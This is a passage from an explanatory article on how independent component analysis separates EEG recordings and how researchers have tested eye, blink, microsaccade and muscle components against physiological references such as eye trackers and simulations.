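# Validating independent components of EEG against known physiological and artifact sources

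## How does independent component analysis separate an EEG recording?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, numbering from about a dozen to a few hundred. An amplifier measures the voltage between each electrode and a reference point hundreds of times a second. Neuroscientists and clinicians usually want the signal from the cortex, where currents at the synapses of many neurons sum to a field that reaches the skin. The electrodes also pick up signals from the eyes, the face and neck muscles, the heart and mains wiring, and a single blink can produce a much larger signal than the cortex does.

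Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that separates an EEG recording into independent components, using only the recording, without a model of the head or a sample of a clean blink. Each component has a time course and a scalp map, which is a fixed set of weights over the electrodes. Researchers use the maps and time courses to attribute components to sources such as blinks, jaw muscle or a patch of visual cortex. Many laboratories delete the components they attribute to the eyes or muscles and analyse what remains, so a wrong attribution damages the data. Researchers have tested these attributions with eye trackers, volunteers whose muscles a drug had paralysed, models of the head, and electrodes inside the skull.

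### What an electrode picks up

A generator is a physical source of a signal, such as an eyeball, a muscle or a patch of cortex. Electric fields from every generator spread almost instantly through brain, fluid, skull and skin, which is called volume conduction. As Makeig, Jung and colleagues pointed out in *Independent Component Analysis of Electroencephalographic Data*, activity at any one point on the scalp therefore comes from a large area of the brain. Volume conduction also makes the readings of neighbouring electrodes strongly correlated. Each reading is a weighted sum over all generators, with weights that depend on each generator's position and orientation and on how well the tissue in between conducts.

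The eyes alone need more than one set of these weights, because blinks and eye movements spread differently across the scalp. The eyeball has a voltage between cornea and retina, so it acts as a small dipole that turns with the gaze. During a blink, the eyelid touches the cornea and changes the conductance there. *Removing electroencephalographic artifacts by blind source separation*, by Jung, Makeig and colleagues, draws on measurements from 1969 and reports that the blink signal fades quickly with distance from the eyes, while the signal of a saccade (a fast jump of the gaze) fades more slowly. At the top of the head, saccades therefore have about twice the effect of blinks.

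Before ICA, researchers usually dealt with artifacts by discarding contaminated stretches of the recording or by using regression. In regression, the experimenter records an electrooculogram (EOG) from electrodes beside the eyes, estimates how much of it appears at each scalp electrode, and subtracts that share. Because volume conduction also carries brain signals to the eye electrodes, the subtraction removes some brain signal from the scalp channels. Regression is hardly usable for muscle artifacts, since every muscle group would need its own reference electrode.

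### The model, with two electrodes

ICA writes the recording as

x = As,

where x is the list of electrode readings at one instant, s is the list of source signals at that instant and A is a matrix of weights that stays the same throughout. Each column of A is the scalp map of one source. The method looks for a second matrix, W, that undoes the mixing:

u = Wx.

If W is the inverse of A, then u equals s. Engineers call the problem blind source separation because A and s are not known beforehand.

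Suppose there are two electrodes, one near the eyes and one at the back of the head, and two sources, a blink and an alpha rhythm (a brain oscillation near 10 Hz):

x1 = 1.0 blink + 0.2 alpha
x2 = 0.3 blink + 1.0 alpha

When the blink is 100 µV and alpha is 10 µV, the front electrode (x1) records 102 µV and the back electrode (x2) records 40 µV. If the weights are known, the sources can be calculated from these two values. The blink is (x1 − 0.2 x2)/0.94 = 94/0.94 = 100 µV, and alpha is (x2 − 0.3 x1)/0.94 = 9.4/0.94 = 10 µV. To clean the recording, set the blink to zero and mix the sources again with the same weights. This leaves 2 µV at the front electrode and 10 µV at the back, exactly what alpha alone would have produced. Regression with the front electrode as the eye channel leaves slightly less alpha at the back, 40 − 0.3 × 102 = 9.4 µV, even with the correct weight of 0.3. The other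 0.6 µV is lost because the front electrode also records 2 µV of alpha, and regression subtracts 0.3 of that along with the blink. Regression also removes the entire signal at the front electrode, including the alpha.

ICA cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the components. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, the standard tutorial, explain that multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing its column of A by the same constant leaves the recording unchanged. For example, a blink of 50 µV with the map (2.0, 0.6) produces the same 100 and 30 µV at the electrodes as a blink of 100 µV with the map (1.0, 0.3). This doesn't affect cleaning, because the product of map and time course stays the same, but the time course of a component has no absolute size and the component's number has no physical meaning.

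The rest depends on assumptions, and they are not equally safe.

The safest assumption in ICA is that sources mix linearly and instantaneously. Vigário, Särelä and colleagues (2000), in *Independent Component Approach to the Analysis of EEG and MEG Recordings*, argued for it on the grounds that most of the energy in these signals lies below 1 kHz, where Maxwell's equations reduce to a form that treats each instant separately and adds fields linearly. ICA also assumes that the mixing matrix A stays fixed, which requires generators that keep their place and orientation and change only in strength. The same paper justified this by the success of older source models built on the same idea.

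Two sources are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, p(s1, s2) = p(s1)p(s2). This is easy to accept for mains hum and cortical activity, or for the heartbeat and cortical activity, but much harder for two patches of cortex. Makeig and colleagues conceded that the model does not account for the known, variable synchronisation of brain generators by common inputs.

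At most one source may have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, for a reason explained below, and there must be no more sources than electrodes. The San Diego group repeatedly called this last assumption "questionable", since nobody knows how many independent signals reach the scalp. To defend it, they took signals recorded directly from the cortex of an epilepsy patient, projected them through a three-shell model of the head onto simulated scalp electrodes, and found that ICA recovered the large sources accurately even among many small ones. This is reassuring for blinks, but less so for a modest cortical source, which may be one of the small ones. When the assumptions fail, ICA can split one source across several components or merge several sources into one.

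### Finding W when nobody knows A

Independent component analysis searches for the unmixing matrix in two steps. The first, whitening, is a linear transformation that makes the signals uncorrelated and gives each unit variance. It is easy to compute from the covariances between electrodes. The mixing that remains is a rotation, which the second step estimates. With n electrodes, the original mixing matrix has n² unknowns and a rotation has n(n − 1)/2. Whitening therefore leaves one unknown angle for two electrodes, and for 22 electrodes it reduces the number of unknowns from 484 to 231.

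Whitening cannot determine that rotation angle, because uncorrelated signals need not be independent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of values that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two values have zero correlation, but when the first is 1, the second must be 0.

ICA uses the shape of the distributions to find the angle. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals usually looks more Gaussian than the signals that went into it, so the directions in which the data look least Gaussian are the most likely to be single sources. One measure of how far a signal is from Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean zero and unit variance is E[y⁴] − 3, where E is the average over time. Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian signal, −1.5 for a steady sine wave, and well above zero for a signal that is mostly quiet with rare large peaks, such as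 blinks.

In the two-electrode example, suppose that blinks and alpha have equal variance over the whole recording, which can happen because blinks are large but rare. With both sources scaled to unit variance, whitening then yields one signal equal to 0.72 × blink + 0.69 × alpha and another equal to −0.69 × blink + 0.72 × alpha. If the blink's kurtosis is 20 and alpha's is −1.5, the first signal has a kurtosis of 0.72⁴ × 20 − 0.69⁴ × 1.5, or about 5. Rotating the axes by about 44 degrees raises this to its maximum of 20, where the first signal is pure blink and the second is pure alpha. If both sources were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero at every angle, and the data could not be used to find the right one. If only one source is Gaussian, the others still determine the rotation.

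Two families of algorithm do this in practice. FastICA, from Helsinki, takes a trial direction w in the whitened data and repeats

w ← E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w,

rescaling w to length one each time, until the direction stops changing. Here g is a bent curve such as tanh, and g′ is its slope. The other family, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995 under the name infomax, adjusts the whole of W in small steps:

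W ← W + μ (I + g(u)uᵀ) W,

where μ is the step size, I the identity matrix and g a curve that depends on the assumed distribution of the sources. Each step climbs the gradient of the likelihood, that is, it makes the recording more probable under the model. The climb ends when the average of g(ui)uj is zero for every pair of different components. If g were a straight line this would only say that the components are uncorrelated. Because g bends, the condition also covers higher-order dependence. The original version could handle only peaked distributions. An extension by Lee and Sejnowski lets each component be either peaked or flat, which matters for mains hum, whose distribution is flat.

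Independent component analysis aims for fully independent components, but real data rarely allow this. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) states that the estimated components "are often not at all independent". For any recording, the algorithm returns the most independent set it can find.

### What principal component analysis does differently

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance in the data, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. It is in effect ICA's whitening step without the rotation. PCA forces its maps to be orthogonal, but the maps of an eye and a patch of cortex need not be.

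In the example with equal variances, the two principal maps are (0.69, 0.72) and (−0.72, 0.69), and neither resembles the blink's map (1.0, 0.3) or alpha's (0.2, 1.0). At the moment of the 100 µV blink, removing only the blink would leave 2 and 10 µV at the electrodes. Deleting the first principal component instead leaves 34 and −32 µV, and deleting the second leaves 68 and 72 µV. PCA does better when blinks are much larger than every other signal, because its first map then nearly matches the blink's. Berg and Scherg used this in 1991 by having subjects blink and move their eyes for a calibration recording. Even in that limit, alpha comes out as −2.6 and 8.6 µV because PCA requires its maps to be at right angles.

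Real recordings show the same pattern. Jung and colleagues ran ICA and PCA on a 13-electrode recording with heavy mains interference. One independent component held 75.1% of the line-noise power, while the best principal component held 57.4% along with a large portion of the brain activity. In another recording, PCA put part of an eye movement into a component that also carried so much EEG that removing it would have left almost no signal.

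### What the first EEG papers offered as proof

ICA came to EEG from research on separating mixed voices. In a 1995 conference abstract, *Independent Component Analysis of EEG Data*, Bartlett, Makeig and colleagues reported a first application of the Bell and Sejnowski algorithm to human EEG. Makeig and colleagues published the full paper in 1996. To make volunteers drowsy, they seated them with eyes closed in a small, warm, dim room and had them press a button whenever a background noise grew louder. From 13 scalp channels and one EOG channel, ICA produced traces that the team interpreted as a theta wave, alpha bursts, slow eye movements, mains noise and scalp muscle activity.

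As evidence, they trained the algorithm twice on the same stretch of data, with different random starting points and learning rates, and compared the outputs. Of the 14 best-matching pairs of components, 11 correlated above 0.95 and none below 0.894. This shows that the algorithm settles on nearly the same answer each time, but not that the answer is physiologically right, since two runs could agree on a wrong one. They labeled the components by looking at the traces. Components computed from alert EEG became more correlated with one another when the subject grew drowsy, and the correlations returned to their earlier level when the subject woke up, so the components were more independent in the state on which the algorithm had been trained.

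Working separately in Helsinki, Vigário (1997), in *Extraction of ocular artefacts from EEG using independent component analysis*, first tested the method on known sources. He mixed three artificial signals (a spiky wave like an epileptic discharge, white noise and a sinusoid) and recovered them. He then decomposed clinical recordings from children aged 9 to 13 and used an electrode above the right eye to identify the eye components. Two components together accounted for the signal in the eye channel, one with a horizontal gradient across the scalp and one with a vertical gradient. Another component contained blinks that were visible at a frontal electrode on the side of the head but did not appear in the eye channel. The alpha rhythm was strong throughout but emerged only among the last components, and he did not report on it. The comparison with the EOG is a flawed test because the eye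 channel was also an input to the decomposition, so some of the agreement was built in.

The next Helsinki experiment avoided this. It used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of the same currents with sensors around the head. In *Independent Component Analysis for identification of artifacts in Magnetoencephalographic recordings*, Vigário, Jousmäki and colleagues produced the artifacts on purpose. One of the team sat under a 122-channel device and, on request, blinked, made saccades and bit his teeth together for up to 20 seconds. A digital watch lay a metre from the helmet, and a piece of metal next to his navel turned breathing into a magnetic signal. The team also recorded EOG and heart activity, which Hyvärinen and Oja note in their account were not used in computing the ICA. Blinks, horizontal eye movements, heartbeat and the watch each appeared in separate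 components, as did biting, which took up two, apparently for two sets of muscles. Breathing was spread over several, perhaps because the metal moved with every breath and so had no fixed map. This is the closest the early literature comes to a controlled test, but it rests on one subject and two minutes of data (with a second recording to check that the result repeated), and the reader has to judge the match by eye from traces printed one above another.

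The San Diego group argued mostly through comparisons. In *Extended ICA Removes Artifacts from Electroencephalographic Recordings*, Jung, Humphries and colleagues decomposed a 19-channel recording with no eye channel and found its three blinks in one component with a frontal map. They also showed that an 8 Hz rhythm at a forehead electrode survived ICA cleaning, whereas regression had removed it. The rhythm was faintly visible in the raw trace, so its survival is fair evidence against overcorrection, the removal of brain activity along with the artifact. The longer 2000 paper added comparisons with PCA and took the simple shape of the scalp maps, which have few peaks, as a sign of localised sources. This is an early form of the argument from equivalent dipoles, single point currents whose predicted map resembles the component's. The paper also reported 185 blinks from an adult autistic subject,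 in which one component held the main deflection and another, also with an eye-like map, appeared mostly after the peak. Jung and colleagues interpreted the two components as distinct processes, but ICA could equally have split a single blink in two, and their data could not show which had happened.

### Three claims that a test may support

A component is *statistically distinct* if its time course is close to independent of the others in the recording. The algorithm aims for this, and researchers can check it by repeating the run or looking for leftover correlations. Vigário and colleagues noted in 2000 that the criterion concerns only amplitude distributions and has no direct connection with the anatomy or physiology of any structure.

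A component may *follow a known source*, meaning that its time course rises and falls with an EOG, eye-tracker or heart recording. Showing this requires a measurement that was not part of the decomposition, which the better early experiments had.

A component is *pure* if it carries the activity of only one generator, and *complete* if it carries all of that generator's activity. Substituting x = As into u = Wx gives u = Ps, where P = WA. Each row of P shows how much each generator contributes to one component, and each column shows how much one generator contributes to each component. A component is pure if its row has a single nonzero entry, and also complete if that entry is the only nonzero one in its column. In a perfect separation, every row and every column of P has exactly one nonzero entry.

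A component can follow its generator very well and still fail here, as the two-electrode example shows. Suppose ICA returns u1 = blink + 0.3 alpha and u2 = alpha. If blink and alpha have equal variances, u1 correlates with the true blink at 0.96, which most people would accept as a match. Deleting u1, however, changes alpha from 2 to −1 µV at the front electrode and from 10 to 9.1 µV at the back.

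Suppose instead that u1 is exactly the blink and u2 is alpha + 0.1 blink. The correlation of u1 with the blink is 1.0, but deleting u1 leaves 4 and 20 µV, twice the correct values, because a tenth of the blink remains in u2. No comparison of u1 with an eye recording would reveal this undercorrection. Finding it would require looking for the blink in all the other components.

Researchers can compute P only in a simulation, because A is unknown in a living head. When there are more generators than electrodes, P has more columns than rows, and even in principle no component can be exactly pure unless the maps happen to line up in special ways. Tests on real heads can at best measure how impure a component is and how much of its generator's activity has gone into other components.

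Other fields also represent data as a weighted sum of learned components. Hyvärinen and Oja describe ICA applied to small patches of photographs, where each patch is a weighted sum of learned patterns and most of the weights are close to zero. Sparse autoencoders apply a related idea to artificial neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's internal activations (the list of numbers a layer produces for each input) from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of these directions with weights that may differ between inputs, much as x is a sum of the columns of A. Basic ICA has as many components as electrodes, but a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so no matrix W can simply invert the sum.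 Instead of independence, it relies on a penalty or a cap that keeps all but a few features at zero on any one input. Researchers name these features much as EEG researchers name components, by looking at when they are active, and they also have to ask whether a learned direction corresponds to something real in the network or is only convenient for rebuilding the data.

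## Do eye components follow what the eyes did?

Eye components are the easiest to test, because an experimenter can film the eyes during the EEG recording and compare the two. But one eye movement produces three signals at the scalp, each with a different origin. ICA separates some of them much better than others, so success with blinks does not imply success with the rest.

### Three signals from the eyes

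When the eyeball turns, its dipole of one to several millivolts turns with it, and the voltage at the electrodes steps to a new level and stays there until the gaze moves again. Plöchl, Ossandón and König (2012), in *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, used 64 electrodes to measure this step in 14 students making saccades of about 11.5 and 23 degrees. Doubling the saccade roughly doubled the step without changing the shape of the scalp map, and leftward saccades gave the mirror image of rightward ones. This suits ICA, which needs fixed maps, but ICA needs at least one component for horizontal movements and another for vertical ones.

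The eyelid produces its own signal when it slides over the positive cornea and connects the cornea electrically to the forehead. Plöchl and colleagues cite older experiments that identify this mechanism. Blinking over a non-metallic artificial eye produces no signal, while moving the lid passively over a healthy eye produces the same signal as a blink. At frontal electrodes, a blink measures about 100 µV. The lid also rises with the eye on upward saccades and keeps sliding for 30 to 300 ms after the eye stops. This late slide adds about 20 µV after a large saccade. It has the same scalp map as a blink, which differs from the map of an eye rotation.

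The muscles that turn the eye produce a spike that starts about 5 ms before a saccade and lasts about 20 ms. Dimigen (2020), in *Optimizing the ICA-based removal of ocular EEG artifacts from free viewing experiments*, collects the evidence that the spike comes from muscle. Patients who have lost an eyeball but kept its muscles still produce the spike, patients with paralysed eye muscles produce little or none, and electrodes inside the skull record it weakly or not at all.

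The spike is much smaller than the signal from a rotation or a blink, but it causes more trouble in studies of the gamma band, the activity above 30 Hz. People who are trying to hold their gaze still make one or two microsaccades a second, involuntary movements of less than one degree. The rotation in a microsaccade is too small to matter much, but the eye muscles still fire and produce a spike. Plöchl and colleagues counted 4,252 microsaccades in trials where students were supposed to keep their eyes still, about one per trial. The rate dropped after a picture appeared and then rebounded, peaking 370 ms after the picture's onset. The spikes therefore cluster when researchers look for a gamma response from visual cortex, and on the scalp they can be mistaken for one.

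### Why a camera is a better reference than the EOG

Since the EOG also picks up brain activity, a component can resemble it just because both contain the same activity from the front of the brain. The eye's voltage also changes with light. It climbs for 10 to 15 minutes when a dark-adapted eye is exposed to bright light, and Plöchl and colleagues cite an estimate that reading gaze from the EOG would require a new calibration about every ten seconds. The usual EOG channel, which subtracts one electrode near the eyes from another, also misses most of the muscle spike, because the spike reaches both electrodes with similar strength. Researchers record the spike with a "radial" EOG, which compares the electrodes around the eyes with one towards the back of the head.

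Brain activity in the EOG can distort a test of eye-artifact correction. In *The Correction of Eye Blink Artefacts in the EEG*, Hoffmann and Falkenstein (2008) compared ICA with two versions of regression. They scored each by the mutual information between the corrected EEG and the original vertical EOG, a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear relations. They treated lower scores as better, and plain regression scored slightly lower than ICA. But a method can also lower the score by removing brain activity that the scalp and eye electrodes both record. Hoffmann and Falkenstein listed overcorrection by regression among the possible explanations for this result.

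A video eye tracker has no electrical contact with the EEG. It follows the pupil, so it can measure gaze direction to within half a degree, and it records a blink as a loss of the pupil. However, the pupil disappears only about 100 ms after the lid starts to move, and software registers a saccade only once the eye passes a speed threshold, which may be why the muscle spike seems to come before the movement. Because a tracker doesn't measure voltage, it can show when an eye component should be active but not how large the signal should be at each electrode.

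### Selecting components by when they are active

Plöchl and colleagues used an eye tracker to choose which components to delete. Students fixated a cross in one of nine positions on a screen, and a pattern of contracting rings appeared in another. In half of the trials the cross then vanished, which was the cue for a saccade to the rings. In the other half the rings jumped to where the student was already looking. The same image thus reached the centre of gaze with and without an eye movement. To record enough eye activity for ICA, the team also had each student blink and look around a grey screen beforehand, which yielded an average of 169 blinks, 561 vertical saccades and 312 horizontal saccades.

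ICA returned 64 components per student, 896 in all. For each one the team divided the variance of its time course during saccades, as timed by the tracker, by its variance during the fixations between them:

R = variance in saccades / variance in fixations.

They deleted every component with R above 1.1. The ratio works for eye rotations because the voltage has almost no variance while the gaze is held but changes as the eye moves. Components from visual cortex tend to show the opposite pattern, since the cortex responds after the eye has landed.

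The rule picked between 3 and 11 components per student. To check it, the team asked two experts to find the eye components by hand. From scalp maps alone the experts picked 36 and 41. With three example trials for each component they picked 52 and 53 and disagreed about a single one. Finally, the team showed them all the saccade trials for any component that they had passed over and that had a ratio above one, and both arrived at the same 67. The maps alone had missed about 30 of these, which is a warning about any laboratory that labels eye components by their maps. The rule found 64 of the 67 and added 7 others, 6 of them from one student with noisy data. (That makes 71 deletions, though the paper elsewhere gives the total as 74.)

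Plöchl and colleagues summarised the match between the rule and the expert labels as an area under the curve of more than 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This makes the rule look better than it is, because only components with a ratio above one were re-examined in the last round, so the rule had already influenced the labels used to score it. The team had also set the threshold of 1.1 after inspecting components from the same recordings. Dimigen provides better support, having tested ten thresholds on other people doing other tasks and found that 1.1 was the lowest that did not increase the damage to brain activity.

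Even if the ratio matched the experts' choices perfectly, it would not show that a component contains only eye activity or only brain activity, because it depends on when the component is active. Suppose a component carries eye signal with a variance of 100 (in arbitrary units) during saccades and none during fixations, plus brain activity with a variance of 4 throughout. Its ratio is 104/4 = 26, far above the threshold of 1.1, and deleting it removes all of that brain activity. Suppose another component is mostly cortical activity, also with a variance of 4, but has a trace of eye signal with a variance of 0.3 during saccades. Its ratio is 4.3/4, or about 1.08, so the component is kept along with the eye signal. If the variance of the eye signal rises to 0.5, the ratio exceeds 1.1 and the component is deleted along with its cortical activity.

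### What the correction changes when the eyes are still

When the eyes are still, an eye component should be inactive, and removing it should not change the data. Plöchl and colleagues tested this on trials without a saccade. The corrected and uncorrected averages differed significantly from 198 ms after the rings moved. When they dropped every trial with a detected microsaccade, the difference shrank and began at 278 ms, and its scalp map resembled that of the muscle spike. They concluded that most of the remaining difference came from microsaccades too small for the eye tracker to detect. The scalp map supports this conclusion, but the later onset is weaker evidence because dropping trials also reduces the power to detect a difference.

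Dimigen used the same idea to measure overcorrection. Twelve people searched for a small grey disc hidden in photographs and another twelve read short stories, all moving their eyes freely, with 45 electrodes and a tracker filming both eyes. Because the eyes tend to freeze briefly when something new appears, he took the interval from 100 ms before to 200 ms after each picture or sentence came up. He kept only the intervals in which the tracker showed no blink, no microsaccade and less than half a degree of drift. This left an average of 38 intervals per person in the search task (only 5 for one participant) and 101 in reading. He then averaged the signal from these intervals with and without the correction and took the difference as overcorrection.

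Every version of ICA he tried changed these intervals. The changes were largest at the front of the head, and most had the scalp maps of eye movements or muscle spikes. Dimigen thinks the deleted eye components were active even while the eyes were still, which would mean they contained more than eye activity.

This test can both overstate and miss damage. The average gaze still moved by up to 0.05 degrees, which amounts to as much as 0.5 to 0.8 µV of real eye signal at the 9.5 to 16 µV per degree that Dimigen quotes for the rotating eye. The test counts the removal of this signal as damage, even though removing it is correct. The test can also miss damage because averaging cancels activity that is not locked to the stimulus. If a deleted component takes part of an ongoing alpha rhythm with it, the average will barely show the loss. The test also covers only 200 ms of response, so it cannot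 detect harm to a frontal source that becomes active later.

### How the training data change the result

Dimigen's main finding was that the damage depends heavily on the data used to train ICA. He trained it on 80 versions of each person's recording, made by combining 20 settings of a high-pass filter (which removes slow changes) with two settings of a low-pass filter (which removes fast ones), each with and without extra copies of the moments around saccades. He then applied each solution to the same unfiltered recording, so only the training differed.

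With no high-pass filter beyond the recording's own 0.016 Hz, ICA left large eye signals in the data and also distorted the still intervals. Removing frequencies below about 2 to 5 Hz gave the least distortion, and stricter filters increased it again. Dimigen attributes the benefit to ICA's bias towards signals with the most power. Slow drifts have a lot of power, and free eye movements add more. In reading, about 85% of saccades point the same way, so their voltage steps add up to about 250 µV by the end of a sentence. He repeated the analysis on twelve new readers and nine new searchers and found largely the same best settings.

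Mennes, Wouters and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of ICA as a tool to remove eye movement artifacts*, trained ICA on ten seconds of EEG, on the complete recording, or only on stretches with eye movements. Training on the eye movements alone made the eye components easier to identify. The team also compared ICA correction with discarding trials and with the Gratton and Coles regression method, and concluded that ICA did as well as the regression. This is modest validation, because both methods could make the same mistake.

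A judgment about the quality of eye components applies to the whole procedure that produced them. The same algorithm can yield good or poor components from the same person's blinks and saccades, depending on how the experimenter filtered the data beforehand.

### The rotating eyeball

The best evidence that components follow a known source is for rotation of the eyeball. Dimigen measured how much of the rotation signal remained after ICA by averaging over rightward saccades and subtracting the voltage at eight electrodes on the left of the forehead and face from the voltage at their counterparts on the right, between 10 and 200 ms after the saccade began. Before correction, the voltage at individual electrodes reached about ±70 µV. ICA reduced the asymmetry at every setting, but visible steps remained when the training data were high-pass filtered below 1.5 Hz. The asymmetry was smallest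 with filters at 2 to 2.5 Hz for searching and 3 to 4 Hz for reading. Above about 5 Hz it tended to reverse, with the right side more negative than the left, so ICA had subtracted too much. In the guided task of Plöchl and colleagues, deleting the selected components removed the steps from the averages completely.

In *Tracking gaze position from EEG*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the direction of gaze from eye components, a stricter test than checking that a component becomes active at the right time. They separated the components with SOBI, a relative of ICA that uses correlations between signals at different time delays instead of the shapes of their distributions. For each person, they fitted a linear model that converted the amplitudes of one horizontal and one vertical eye component into a position on the screen, using 32 saccades to dots in known places. They then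 tested the model on a second task, in which people followed a moving dot. The average error across 18 people was about one degree.

This is strong evidence that eye components follow eye movements, since it concerns the size and direction of each movement as well as its timing. However, Sun and colleagues chose components partly because they responded in opposite ways to opposite saccades, so some of the sensitivity to direction comes from the selection. They also calibrated against the positions of the dots rather than measured eye positions, and used their eye tracker only to exclude people who had missed too many trials.

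A component can follow the gaze to within a degree and still contain other signals. Sun and colleagues report from their earlier work that, for most people, a model with a dipole in each eye left less than 5% of such a component unexplained, and they treat this as an upper limit on the brain activity in it. That argument depends on what a dipole fit can prove, and Dimigen's still intervals give a reason for caution. For eye rotation, the evidence supports the claims that the components are statistically distinct and that they follow the eyes. With suitable training, the deleted components together also capture nearly all of the rotation artifact, but none of these studies has shown that they contain nothing else.

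### The eyelid and the response after a blink

Blinks are large and rare, which is ideal for ICA. Hoffmann and Falkenstein had people look at a cross for ten minutes and blink when they liked, which they did about four times a minute. ICA produced a blink component in all 16 usable recordings, and two for one person. Within 50 ms of the peak of a blink, these components accounted for 99.58% of the variance on average. That number is partly circular, because high variance at the blink was one of the criteria for choosing the components and the EOG electrodes were among the inputs to ICA.

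After the correction, a positive wave remained at the back of the head about 250 ms after the peak of the blink. It appeared after ICA and both versions of regression, and its size did not differ significantly between the three.

The late wave could be an error introduced by the correction. To test this, Hoffmann and Falkenstein built recordings whose blink-free signal they knew. They made some by removing the real blinks from a person's EEG and adding an average blink back to each channel with random weights, and others by mixing a blink component from one person with brain components from eight other people. ICA recovered the blink-free signal almost perfectly in both kinds, and no late wave appeared. They concluded that the wave in the real data was a physiological response to the eye reopening.

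The simulation supports only the first half of that conclusion. The same correction produced no wave when applied to simulated blinks, so an error of the correction is unlikely. But the simulated blinks involved no real eye opening, so they could not evoke a visual response. They also could not contain a second eye signal with a different map, such as a small eye movement during reopening. The wave's absence from the simulation is therefore equally compatible with the real wave being a brain response or leftover eye signal that the simulation did not include.

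Other evidence suggests that the wave comes from the brain. Leftover eye signal should be strongest at the forehead, but this wave was strongest over visual cortex. The timing also fits a visual response. The lid interrupts vision for 100 to 300 ms, and in Dimigen's recordings the response of visual cortex to the new image after a saccade peaks at about 110 ms. If the pupil reappears 100 to 150 ms after the peak of the blink, a visual response would arrive at roughly 250 ms. Plöchl and colleagues also cite a finding that the potentials after a blink change with the level of illumination, as a visual response would. Recording blinks in complete darkness would test this directly, because the lid would still move but there would be nothing to see.

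What researchers should remove depends on whether the wave is an artifact or a brain response. Hoffmann and Falkenstein suggested that it could count as an artifact because it follows blinks, and that ICA might be able to remove it. If it is a response of visual cortex, removing it would be overcorrection, and a flat line after each blink would be the wrong target. The wave's survival is mildly encouraging, because it shows that the blink component evidently had not absorbed all of a response that follows every blink. However, their maps showed a small positive remainder at the peak of the blink, so the component may not have captured the blink completely.

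Plöchl and colleagues found another possible impurity. Their eyelid components shifted during horizontal saccades, although the scalp recordings showed no sign of a lid signal then. They did not determine whether the lid moves slightly with the eye in that direction, as others had proposed from dipole models, or whether the eyelid component contains some of the eye-rotation signal. Keeping the two signals in separate components was still clearly useful, because regression, which had to use one set of weights for both, removed too much during blinks and too little during saccades at the electrodes towards the back of the head.

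Eye-tracking studies have tested blink components less directly than rotation components. The ratio of Plöchl and colleagues compares saccades with fixations, so it detects an eyelid component only because the lid also moves with upward saccades. In a June 2024 note on the code accompanying his paper, Dimigen warned that the rule can miss blink components when people make only horizontal saccades, and advised adding an automatic classifier for them. The evidence supports the claim that blink components are distinct and follow blinks. It also suggests that they are nearly complete, but their purity is mostly untested.

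### The muscle spike

ICA does worst with the muscle spike at the start of a saccade. After Plöchl and colleagues deleted their eye components, about a quarter of the average spike remained for every saccade direction except upwards. The accompanying burst of gamma activity fell by about 85%, and the spike of microsaccades fell to about a third of its original size. They suggest that the signal is too brief for ICA to isolate, and perhaps that the individual muscle units are too weak.

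Hipp and Siegel (2013), in *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, looked for an independent component for the microsaccade spike in 24 people who fixated a cross while two bars moved across the screen. In 6 of them, they found no component that clearly represented it. They used a dense cap of 126 electrodes but had no eye tracker. They had also discarded all trials with larger eye movements, so microsaccades were the only eye movements left in the data for ICA.

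Deleting the spike components that they did find helped. Before the correction, gamma power in the region of the brain model nearest the eye muscles rose and fell with the microsaccade rate, which explained 28% of its variation over time. After ICA, the rate explained 4%, which was still significant. When they instead cut out the data within 150 ms of each microsaccade, it explained effectively none. The comparison somewhat favours cutting, because they used the radial EOG both to find the microsaccades to cut and to calculate the rate, so a spike too small to cross the detection threshold would be missed in both steps.

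Dimigen's results suggest that much of the problem comes from the training data. The spike occupies only a few samples per saccade, so it has little influence on the ICA fit. Its frequencies also reach at least 90 Hz, so the common practice of filtering out frequencies above 40 Hz removes much of what ICA would need. Dimigen kept frequencies up to 100 Hz, copied the 30 ms around every saccade onset, and appended these copies until they made up half of the training data. To measure how much of the spike remained, he compared the strength of the field over the whole scalp from 8 ms before to 6 ms after the onset with its strength at a quiet moment about 50 ms earlier.

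With this training and a high-pass filter at 2 Hz, ICA removed almost all of the spike and its gamma burst in both tasks. More typical training, on data filtered to 1 to 40 Hz and without the copies, left part of the spike visible. The copies did not increase the number of deleted components, so the gain came from better components. A very strict high-pass filter also suppressed the spike, but it spoiled the correction of rotation. Multiple Source Eye Correction, which takes its maps of the eye signals from calibration saccades, corrected rotation as well as ICA did but left about a third of the spike.

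The evidence that the spike is distinct thus fails in six of Hipp and Siegel's volunteers, a quarter of the sample, and nobody has tried Dimigen's training on them. At the threshold of 1.1, Dimigen deleted an average of 5.3 components per person in the search task and 4.0 in reading, then measured how much of the spike was left. The deleted components together held nearly all of it, but this doesn't show whether any one of them contained the spike and nothing else.

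## Do muscle components capture what the muscles contribute?

ICA has trouble with the spike at the start of a saccade, even though the spike comes from a few tiny muscles and a camera can record when they act. The muscles of the forehead, jaw, scalp and neck are larger and can contract at any time, often without visible movement, so researchers have tested muscle components by controlling the muscles instead of observing them. They have told volunteers to tense their muscles, paralysed the muscles with a drug, or chosen a movement during which muscle and brain activity change the recorded power in opposite directions.

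### Why muscle is harder than the eyes

A motor unit is a nerve cell and the bundle of muscle fibres it drives. Each time the cell fires, a brief voltage pulse travels along the fibres and they contract. The electromyogram (EMG), the signal that electrodes pick up from a muscle, is the sum of pulses from many motor units firing out of step. An eyeball is a single generator whose scalp map ICA can learn from a few hundred saccades, whereas a clenched jaw involves dozens of small generators at the side of the head, with slightly different maps.

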